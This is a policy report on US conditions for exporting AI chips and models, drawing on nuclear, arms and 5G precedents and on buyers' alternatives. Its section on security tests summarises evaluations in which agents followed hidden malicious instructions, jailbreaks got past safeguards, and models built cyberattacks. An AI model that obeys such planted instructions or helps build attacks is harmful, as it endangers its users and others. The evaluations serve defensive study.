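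The November rule already offers lighter treatment in return for reports, but only to companies with American headquarters. A Malaysian operator with excellent records still needs a licence for every purchase, while an American competitor in the same country does not. BIS could offer the Malaysian company the same exemption if its chips passed regular location checks and an independent auditor could inspect its customer records. Both conditions would be necessary, because location checks alone would have found nothing wrong at the data centre in Johor.

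## Earlier exports sold with conditions

Long before it licensed AI chips for the Gulf, the United States attached conditions to exports of reactors and weapons. It later pressed other countries to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G phone networks. These cases show which conditions buyers accepted, who checked compliance, and what the US government did about breaches.

### Nuclear reactors and section 123

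American companies may not export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has signed a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The agreement permits trade without promising any, and each export still needs its own licence. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list nine conditions for countries without nuclear weapons:

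1. Safeguards on American material and equipment, meaning the inspections and accounting that would reveal diversion to weapons, continue forever.
2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to all the country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those without American supplies.
3. The buyer uses nothing from the United States for explosives or any other military purpose.
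4. The United States can demand everything back if the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
5. The buyer passes nothing on without American consent.
6. The buyer keeps the material physically secure.
7. The buyer gets American approval before enriching or reprocessing the material.
8. The buyer gets American approval for storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
9. The same terms cover anything the buyer makes with sensitive American nuclear technology.

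Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. They cause most of the arguments because both can produce material for either power stations or bombs.

The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions, but Congress must then approve the agreement. An agreement without exemptions takes effect after a 90-day review unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the President can veto. If a buyer tests a nuclear device or materially breaches its agreement, the United States must stop nuclear exports to it, although the President can waive this requirement.

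The United Arab Emirates accepted two further conditions in 2009. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and to bring the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force before American exports began. Ordinary safeguards largely limit inspectors to sites that the government has declared, a gap that became obvious after Iraq and North Korea worked on weapons in secret. The Protocol lets inspectors follow up signs of undeclared sites. An American spokesman called the Emirati agreement the "gold standard".

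Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 agreements in place, of which only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet that standard. Many more of America's nuclear partners accepted the Additional Protocol's extra inspections than agreed to give up a technology permanently. Only Argentina and Brazil lack a protocol, and they have a regional inspection system instead. American pressure probably explains only part of the protocol's wide acceptance, since 146 are in force, many in countries without a section 123 agreement.

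### When other countries sell reactors

The United States dominated the reactor trade in the 1960s but has since lost that dominance. Work began on 33 foreign-built reactors between 2000 and about 2020. American companies supplied four of them, while Russian and Chinese companies supplied 19. Russia often provides financing too, and lent Bangladesh 90% of the cost of a nuclear plant. It also takes back used fuel from the reactors it builds abroad, which relieves the buyer of a difficult problem.

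Saudi Arabia could therefore refuse the Emirati terms. It negotiated with Washington for more than a decade and invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. Earlier administrations insisted on tougher inspections or a ban on enrichment and reprocessing. Until fiscal year 2025, Congress also restricted the use of certain funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia unless the kingdom accepted such conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*.

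Trump dropped both demands in the agreement the two governments signed in July 2026. According to an analysis of the text by the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, Saudi Arabia does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors get extra access at 24 hours' notice, but only to sites where the kingdom cooperates with the United States. A two-year joint study will consider uranium enrichment, initially to no more than 5%, the level for ordinary reactor fuel. The United States might then supply enrichment technology, which it has never transferred to a country without nuclear weapons.

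In return, Saudi Arabia agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", a list that will presumably favour American companies. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the White House also insists that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords before cooperation begins, a condition that does not appear in the agreement. As in the Gulf chip deals, the United States sought commercial and diplomatic benefits as well as security.

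Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, reports that the Senate voted 50 to 49 on 8 December against advancing a resolution to block the agreement. Supporters of the agreement argued that Riyadh would otherwise turn to China. Jim Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, argued for it, though a year earlier he had said that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. Marco Rubio wrote a bill to require that standard when he was a senator, but as Secretary of State he co-signed the memorandum to the President on this agreement, which does not meet it.

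Competition is a weaker explanation for the concession on enrichment than it seems. Russia and China both sell reactors, but neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Menton writes that neither has shown much interest in transferring it to any customer. Russia's state company Rosatom likes to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, so it would lose business if its customers made their own. The Saudis could credibly threaten to buy a Chinese reactor, but a Chinese enrichment plant was much less likely. The administration apparently wanted the reactor orders enough to offer more than Russia or China had. Those orders may not come. The Bush administration promised reactor sales when it relaxed the rules for India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since the 2008 agreement.

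A concession to one buyer weakens the terms for others. The UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States allows for revision if a neighbour gets easier terms. In November 2025, Trump ended American opposition to uranium enrichment in South Korea. Governments that buy AI chips likewise have reason to compare their terms with those other buyers get.

The nuclear precedent fits chips better than models. Inspectors can count chips, as they can weigh uranium, and a buyer that returns a chip no longer has it. The right to demand model weights back would be worth little, because the buyer may have kept a copy. A section 123 agreement typically runs for 30 years, which suits a reactor that runs for 40 or more, but a safety test written for one AI model may be out of date within a year. The Additional Protocol's history is still useful for chips, because visits to licensed data centres would miss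 chips moved to an unlicensed one, just as visits to declared sites missed secret weapons work in Iraq.

### Arms sales and end-use checks

Foreign governments that buy American weapons promise to use them only for authorised purposes, to keep them secure, and not to pass them on without permission. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts transfers of weapons and military services at $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024.

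For sales between governments, Defense Department staff at American embassies do most of the checking. They make at least one routine check each quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. One officer noticed vehicle markings which suggested that the army had given the vehicles to an unauthorised unit. For more sensitive items, such as some missiles and night-vision devices, staff inspect the storage site every year and compare serial numbers with their records. One officer told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and examined the missile if a seal was broken.

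The State Department checks buyers in commercial arms sales before and after shipment through a separate programme called Blue Lantern. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 had an unfavourable result, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department chooses cases by risk rather than at random, so the unfavourable share across all sales is presumably lower.

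Finding a problem often led to no action. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have broken the terms of a sale. The State Department is supposed to investigate these, but it had no required steps or deadlines, and GAO found that in one case officials had done nothing. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019, and it had no records to show whether it had considered the legal criteria for reporting the others. Many of the 150 incidents may have been minor, such as a lost device or a badly locked storeroom, but Congress could not tell without those records.

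The penalty for violating the terms of an American arms sale may discourage enforcement. A buyer that substantially violates them loses access to further American weapons if the President or Congress makes a formal finding, so officials who value the relationship have a strong reason to avoid making one. The Gulf chip deals have the same weakness.

The checks are also much better at finding missing weapons than misused ones. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to detect use for unauthorised purposes. An inventory shows whether a missile is still in its container, but not what a fired missile hit. Officials learned of 12 potential violations from the news or social media, and of another 15 incidents from the buyers' own reports.

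US monitoring of weapons sent to Ukraine and Israel shows how much such checks depend on the seller's own effort. Pentagon auditors first criticised the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, then found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks, The Intercept (2025) reported. Some of the gain may reflect a 2022 rule change that let partners in war zones count their own weapons and report the results. In Israel, the Pentagon's Inspector General found that the department had only partly complied with its own monitoring rules after October 2023, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Improperly Tracked Over Half of US Military Aid for Israel* (2025). The share of weapons properly tracked fell from about 70% before the war to less than half afterwards. The Institute opposes such aid, but the finding is the Inspector General's. Both buyers depended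 heavily on American weapons, so the United States had the leverage to insist on checks.

The Commerce Department's BIS took over export controls on most ordinary firearms in 2020, but it lacks its own inspectors in some regions where diversion is likely, so it may ask the International Trade Administration to carry out checks. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) warned of a conflict of interest, because a trade officer might introduce an American company to a foreign gun dealer and later have to investigate that dealer. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to deal with such conflicts. The International Trade Administration also runs the Exports programme. If BIS asked it to inspect a data centre in a country without an export control officer, the inspector might be the person who had helped to arrange the sale.

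Annual inventories by serial number would work much the same way for AI chips. Misuse would be harder to notice, because journalists can photograph the remains of a missile but misuse of a model leaves no such public trace. A data centre may also serve thousands of customers who come and go, whereas an arms buyer is usually a single government. And a buyer of fighter jets has a reason to keep its promises because it needs American spare parts and training for decades, unlike someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

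### Huawei and 5G

The United States campaigned against Huawei because American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the company's equipment to spy on networks or disrupt them, which Huawei denied. No large American company made a full range of 5G network equipment, so the United States wanted other countries to buy from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or Samsung of South Korea.

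In 2020 the State Department brought sympathetic governments and phone companies together in the Clean Network. Members promised to use only trusted suppliers for 5G, and the programme also covered apps, cloud services and undersea cables. By the end of the year the department counted more than 50 countries as members. Like Pax Silica, the Clean Network relied on declarations, and it had no inspectors or penalties for members that kept their Chinese equipment.

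American officials also offered money. In January 2021 the Development Finance Corporation signed a framework agreement to help Ecuador refinance several billion dollars of debt, much of it owed to China, and Ecuador joined the Clean Network. But in 2022 Ecuador negotiated debt relief directly with Chinese banks. Brazil endorsed the Clean Network's principles in November 2020, after American officials had offered to finance equipment from suppliers other than Huawei. A year later, Brazil still let its phone companies use Huawei.

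| Country | What it did | Evidence on why |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Barred Huawei from 5G in 2018 | Its own security advice, two years before the Clean Network |
| Britain | Limited Huawei's share in January 2020, then banned new purchases in July | Officials cited American chip controls on Huawei |
| Sweden | Banned Huawei from new 5G networks in October 2020 | Advice from its armed forces and security service |
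| Germany | Agreed with phone companies in 2024 to remove Chinese parts from core networks by the end of 2026 | Officials cited security and dependence on China |
| Brazil | Kept Huawei out of a separate government network only | Phone companies already used its equipment and feared the cost of replacing it |
| United Arab Emirates | Kept Huawei | Declined to change course even with American fighter jets at stake |

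Britain provides the best evidence because it made two decisions about Huawei within six months. In January 2020 it allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of British networks, despite American warnings that intelligence sharing might suffer. In May, BIS restricted the use of American technology to make chips for Huawei. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then concluded that Huawei would have to switch to components whose security the centre could not vouch for. In July the British government banned phone companies from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove it from their networks by 2027.

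The timing suggests that the chip controls achieved what months of diplomacy had not, though other things had also changed. Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled over Huawei in March, and relations with China had worsened over Hong Kong and the pandemic.

Even an attractive offer may not persuade a country to accept conditions. At the end of 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on a $23 billion arms package that included up to 50 F-35 fighters. The obstacles included American demands over Huawei, cost, and restrictions on how the Emirates could use the jets. G42 later agreed to give up its Chinese partners to work with Microsoft, but this was easier for a single company than rebuilding phone networks would have been for a country.

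The countries that excluded Huawei were generally American allies with their own security worries, and most could afford the alternatives. Promises of finance have worked less well, possibly because the governments most interested in cheap loans were also the ones for which Huawei's low prices mattered most.

Replacing phone network equipment is slow and expensive. Congress eventually provided nearly $5 billion to remove Chinese equipment from American networks, mostly those of small rural companies. A country that had chosen Ericsson was therefore likely to stay with it for years. A customer can replace an AI model much faster, sometimes by changing a few lines of code, and can use several models at once. A promise to exclude a supplier is also harder to check for AI, because an engineer can see whose equipment is on a mast but can't tell from the outside who made a model file on a private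 server.

### Allied controls during the Cold War

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. It kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto an exception. American companies that obeyed the rules therefore had less reason to fear losing sales to German or Japanese competitors. Even so, in the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

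Allies now coordinate informally, through the G7 and temporary coalitions, according to an opinion piece in The Wire China. Pax Silica does not replace CoCom, because no signatory can veto another's sales.

The relationship between the American government and its technology companies has changed even more. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue that companies accepted Cold War controls partly because they depended on federal money. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. Companies that lost sales in the Eastern Bloc could expect to earn more from the government, and they did not want to anger their largest backer.

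| | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share of US research spending | 65% (1960) | 19% (2024) |
| Business share | 33% (1960) | 75% (2024) |
| Role of government as a customer | The only buyer of early semiconductors | Under 1% of sales at companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet |
| Role of China as a customer | Largely closed to American technology | More than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm (2022) |

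Bloomfield and Gordon think this dependence on foreign sales explains why American chip policy keeps swinging between strict and lax. Each new restriction costs the companies money, and they lobby until the government eases it. Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for research in the industries that lose sales. That could make the rules more stable, but taxpayers would be supporting some of the richest companies in the world. They acknowledge this objection and reply that the credits could go to research rather than to profits.

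Their argument also applies to conditions short of a ban. A chip company that expects the government to relax its conditions next year has little reason to invest in costly checks on its customers this year. The Exports programme offers companies some help in return for cooperation, but far less than the research money and orders that made the government so hard to refuse in 1960.

### Where AI differs

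| | Reactors | Weapons | 5G equipment | AI chips | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer copy it cheaply? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| How soon does a newer version matter? | Decades | Years to decades | About a decade | A year or two | Months |
| Who leads the technology? | Mostly state-owned or state-backed companies | Private companies that work mainly for governments | Private companies | Private companies | Private companies |
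| Who checks after a sale? | The IAEA | American officials | National regulators, where rules exist | BIS, with few inspectors abroad | No dedicated inspectorate |

On most rows of the table, chips are more like the older exports than like model weights. Chips also age quickly, which gives the United States some of the leverage that Rosatom gets from selling fuel. For models, the best substitute for inspections is to sell access through an interface and keep the weights in the United States.

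During the Cold War, the US government was often the main customer for new technology and could learn how it worked. Private companies lead AI development and know far more about their newest models than any government does, so officials who want to write a safety condition depend on those companies for much of the evidence. Foreign inspectors would depend on them even more.

The lack of an inspection agency may be easier to remedy, at least for chips. The Wire China piece suggests learning from the campaign against terrorist finance after 2001. American authorities imposed billions of dollars in penalties on banks such as HSBC and BNP Paribas, which pushed banks around the world to set up customer checks. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, assesses each country's rules against money laundering and presses countries with weak rules to improve them. A similar body could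 assess whether governments know where their large data centres are and require them to identify their customers. It would not need to visit every site, but it would need a threat comparable to banks losing access to dollars. The closest equivalent for data centres is losing access to American chips.

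## What buyers can choose instead

The US government's leverage over a buyer is what the buyer would lose by refusing the conditions and taking its best alternative. A buyer will accept conditions as long as

cost of the conditions < value of the American offer − value of the best alternative

Suppose a bank expects to gain $10 million a year from an American model and $9 million from a Chinese one that it runs itself. It will accept US conditions that cost it less than $1 million a year. A data-centre company that expects $200 million from Nvidia chips, and only $40 million from the few Huawei chips it could get, will accept conditions that cost it almost $160 million. US leverage therefore depends as much on the competition as on the quality of the American product, and it differs greatly between layers of the AI stack.

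| Layer | Best alternative for a foreign buyer | Loss from refusing American terms |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Huawei's chips, in small numbers | Large for anyone who wants a big data centre |
| Cloud | Alibaba Cloud or a local provider | Moderate, and small for a small user |
| Closed models | A Chinese open-weight model, some months behind | Small for routine work, larger for difficult programming |
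| Open-weight models | Another open-weight model | Almost none |
| Applications | A local developer's product | Mostly the cost of switching |

### Chips and cloud

Chips give Washington most of its leverage. American companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips sold outside China, and their main Chinese rival, Huawei, makes too few to replace them. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026. A 910C has only about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's GB300, so those chips would have the combined peak speed of roughly 200,000 GB300s, while Humain alone has said it wants 600,000 Nvidia chips.

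Chinese AI companies are short of computing power and also compete with foreign buyers for Huawei's chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Beijing developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Ahmed (2026) thought in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a still-maturing domestic chip industry.

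The shortage may not last. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing discouraged its own developers from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. This leaves Huawei with even fewer chips to export in the short run, but in the longer run it gives the company the revenue to expand, which might give foreign buyers a real alternative.

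Choosing Huawei also carries a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using its Ascend chips, including the 910C, could break American export law, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. A buyer that switches to Huawei to avoid the conditions on Nvidia chips may therefore still face American rules.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took about 63% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. That share overstates how much foreign buyers depend on them, because it includes the American market and a lot of ordinary data storage. A ministry with modest needs can rent from Alibaba or a local company instead. But a local company that wants to offer powerful AI services usually needs American chips too. In the five countries that the November rule singles out, it also needs a licence that its American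 competitors can avoid.

Buyers of applications have the most freedom, because many companies can build a decent one on somebody else's model. Even American applications may run on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy. The committees questioned Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor for their investigation.

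### How widely do people use Chinese models?

The most quoted figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models from one account. Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they made up about 61% of usage among the top models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

The 61% figure is a poor estimate of the Chinese share of all AI use. Most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use those companies' own products or buy access through a cloud provider, and OpenRouter counts neither. It also misses Chinese models that companies run on their own servers, so the figure could be too high or too low. The figure covers only the top models, and the Chinese share may be different among less popular ones.

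OpenRouter also counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, rather than money. Suppose Chinese models cost $1 per million tokens on average and the others cost $5. A 61% share of the tokens would then be a much smaller share of the spending:

61 × $1 / (61 × $1 + 39 × $5) ≈ 24%

The figure is more useful as evidence about leverage. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a line of code, and many presumably came to the service to compare prices. With switching this easy, they send most of their requests to Chinese models. An exporter that attached expensive conditions to an American model would probably lose these customers first.

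Downloads are a second measure. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that downloads of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. But DeepSeek first became famous that month. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, later found that Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads of new open models over a year and American developers had about 16%. A download can be a student's experiment or the start of a service for a million people, so download shares do not measure use very well either.

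Together, these figures are good evidence that Chinese models lead among open-weight models and among cost-conscious developers, but they do not show that most of the world's AI use has moved to them.

### What a buyer gives up in quality

The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI have evaluated several Chinese models, which helps in estimating what a buyer would lose by choosing one.

In April 2026 they tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) combined the results with a method from educational testing, in which models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

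p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the odds differ by a factor of about

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek had estimated the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On a task that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 has about a 7% chance. DeepSeek V4 did relatively badly on the two benchmarks in CAISI's evaluation whose questions were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

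The average conceals large differences between tasks. In July CAISI published a test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. These are some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 97% | 99% | 100% | 99.5% |
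| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | Not tested | 21% | 41% | 57% |

A ministry that wants to summarise letters or answer citizens' questions would probably lose very little by using either Chinese model. A software company or a security team that looks for flaws in its own systems would lose much more.

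American models are no longer clearly cheaper to use. In NIST's 2025 evaluation, an American model matched DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. Across the seven, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Tests of security and safeguards

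Poor security can outweigh a low price. The 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In some tests, each model ran an agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, and the material the agent read contained hidden malicious instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents using leading American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

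This may no longer hold for newer Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked in the final test. Attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model did work, and needed fewer attempts than against American closed models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when the testers asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

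Hijacking threatens a buyer more directly than weak safeguards against misuse do. A bank whose agent obeys a hidden instruction may lose its own money and data, so it has a good reason to pay for a more robust model. A model that helps users build cyberattacks mostly endangers other people, and some customers prefer a model that refuses less. Evidence of poor safeguards may therefore persuade governments to demand conditions without persuading many buyers to choose the American product.

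The gap in hacking ability has also shrunk. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The tests since then show how quickly a particular American advantage can disappear:

- In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind. It reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, which the best models managed on 20 on average.
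- In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai's next model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.
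- In December, British testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on new simulated networks, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On one network it completed the attack in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5. Neither model could break into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

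Mythos 5 is one of the two models that Lutnick withheld from foreigners in June. Six months later, anyone could download a model that was about as good at this kind of attack. Washington's leverage from any one closed model therefore runs out within months, and only buyers who need the latest abilities have a lasting reason to accept US terms.

CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Lutnick announced the 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evidence is better than that quotation suggests, because CAISI chose its benchmarks for the DeepSeek V4 test before seeing the results and reproduced some of DeepSeek's own scores. The British institute independently measured a similar gap for GLM-5.2. However, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, so its security results may not apply to customers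 who use the developer's service in China.

### The Chinese offer has conditions too

A buyer that switches to a Chinese model may still depend on its supplier. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese developers run heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing power. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe Beijing's approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

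The committees' warning about future prices is plausible, although they have an obvious interest in making Chinese models sound dangerous. A company that has already downloaded a model can usually keep running it, so the risk mainly concerns updates and later versions. A downloaded model still gives the buyer more security than an interface that the seller can close immediately.

### Reactions to the June order

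The June order on Anthropic's models gave foreign governments an example of such a closure. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three reactions that followed within days. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

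The order almost certainly didn't prompt anyone to build these models, since training and testing take longer than a few days. It did give their developers a good sales argument at a convenient time. It is harder to tell whether many customers then switched, because the growth on OpenRouter began long before June.

Five days after the order, Hsiao (2026) described a wider movement towards sovereign AI in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*. Sovereign AI usually means that a country controls its own data centres, models and staff. Canada and the European Union had begun to pay for this well before the order. In December 2024, Canada announced plans to spend up to C$2 billion on domestic computing power. In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The order strengthened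 the case for these programmes, but their earlier dates show that the wish for independence also had other causes.

Both programmes also depend on American technology. Four European gigafactories would need about 400,000 chips, and no European company makes comparable ones in such numbers. The EU could gain considerable control over its data and models this way, but it would still have to buy chips from American companies. A national data centre also makes the government a larger customer for chips, the layer of AI technology over which Washington has the most leverage.

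### India spreads its risks

India has avoided relying on any one supplier. It joined Pax Silica, and its national AI programme pays for large numbers of mostly American chips that Indian researchers and start-ups can rent cheaply. The programme also finances Indian language models. In January 2025 India's technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's open-weight model on Indian servers to keep users' data in India. Around the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices.

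This combination makes sense for a country that has a border dispute with China and does not want to depend on Washington. India needs American chips for now, so it has a reason to accept security conditions on them. It has much less reason to accept conditions on models, because it can run open-weight ones and is funding the development of its own. Conditions are unlikely to push India into buying Chinese chips, since it distrusts China more than it dislikes American requirements.

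### Singapore asks for trusted access

Singapore responded to the November rule by offering to cooperate. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to a report the day after the announcement (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). The government also said it did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

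Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the US check how companies in Singapore use their chips, but said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. His government had shown some good faith. Tham (2026) reports in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that it let BIS inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed, the cloud company under suspicion, in June 2025, and that Singapore's police and customs had begun investigating several companies that February. But the inspection did not settle American suspicions about Megaspeed.

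Singapore can also argue that sales figures exaggerate its importance as a destination. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there, because most went straight from the factory to other countries. The same figures worry American officials because a company that buys chips in one country and takes delivery in another is harder to track.

The talks have so far produced friendly statements but no published exemption. Teo and Kessler agreed on 17 November to work out practical arrangements for continued access. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports that Helberg of the State Department said on 1 December that he wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". The licence requirement still applied, although Singapore had reason to expect better treatment as a founding member of Pax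 Silica.

Singapore has been less deferential to Washington on AI models than on chips. The government asks Washington for chips, but according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national language model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

### Do strict conditions drive buyers to China?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a government that sees access to American AI suddenly disappear will reasonably look elsewhere, and that a Chinese open-weight model will be the easiest alternative to find. They also argue that years of chip controls pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and release them for free. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also worries that the US, having bet on frontier models, is losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

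The growth of Chinese models is weak evidence that US export conditions push foreign buyers towards them, because American companies, which face no export conditions when they buy American models, are adopting Chinese ones too. The House Homeland Security Committee found that these companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as American ones. Foreign buyers would have the same reasons to choose them even if Washington dropped every condition. The conditions may add to the appeal of Chinese models, but nobody has measured by how much.

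The opposite view, taken in the Lawfare article on the Gulf deals, is that Chinese chips are so scarce that most buyers have to accept American terms. Huawei's output supports this, but the argument covers only chips. A data centre that accepts every American security measure can still run Qwen, unless its licence forbids it. So this view is mostly right about chips and the other is mostly right about models, and which matters more depends on the buyer.

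**A rich Gulf state** wants hundreds of thousands of chips, and only American companies can supply them. It would probably accept strict conditions on guards, inspections and customers rather than give up its plans. G42 broke with its Chinese partners for this reason. Conditions on models would be harder to impose. The Emirates' K2-Think builds on the Chinese model Qwen, and a Gulf government has the money and chips to adapt whichever model it likes. Chip scarcity therefore gives the United States leverage over hardware, but strict terms on models could well lead the buyer to choose a Chinese developer.

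**A middle-income Asian state** such as Malaysia is in a harder position, because its data-centre industry needs American chips and hoped for Chinese customers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. In November 2026 the government told operators to comply with the American rule. Both episodes suggest that Washington has considerable leverage there. But if the conditions are too strict, Malaysia may lose the investment, since Huawei does not have enough spare chips to fill the data centres. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) warned that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. A government that loses an industry this way may be the first to turn to Huawei once the company has chips to spare.

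**A poor African state** may not buy advanced chips. Its health ministry might instead want a service that answers 10,000 questions a day from nurses, each with about 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At the prices CAISI listed in May 2026, that costs about $35 a day with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $30 with GPT-5.4 mini, or roughly $13,000 and $11,000 a year. The ministry can afford either, and the two models were about equally capable in CAISI's tests, so even modest conditions could decide which one it chooses. If the American package required a $50,000 annual audit, the audit would cost several times as much as the service.

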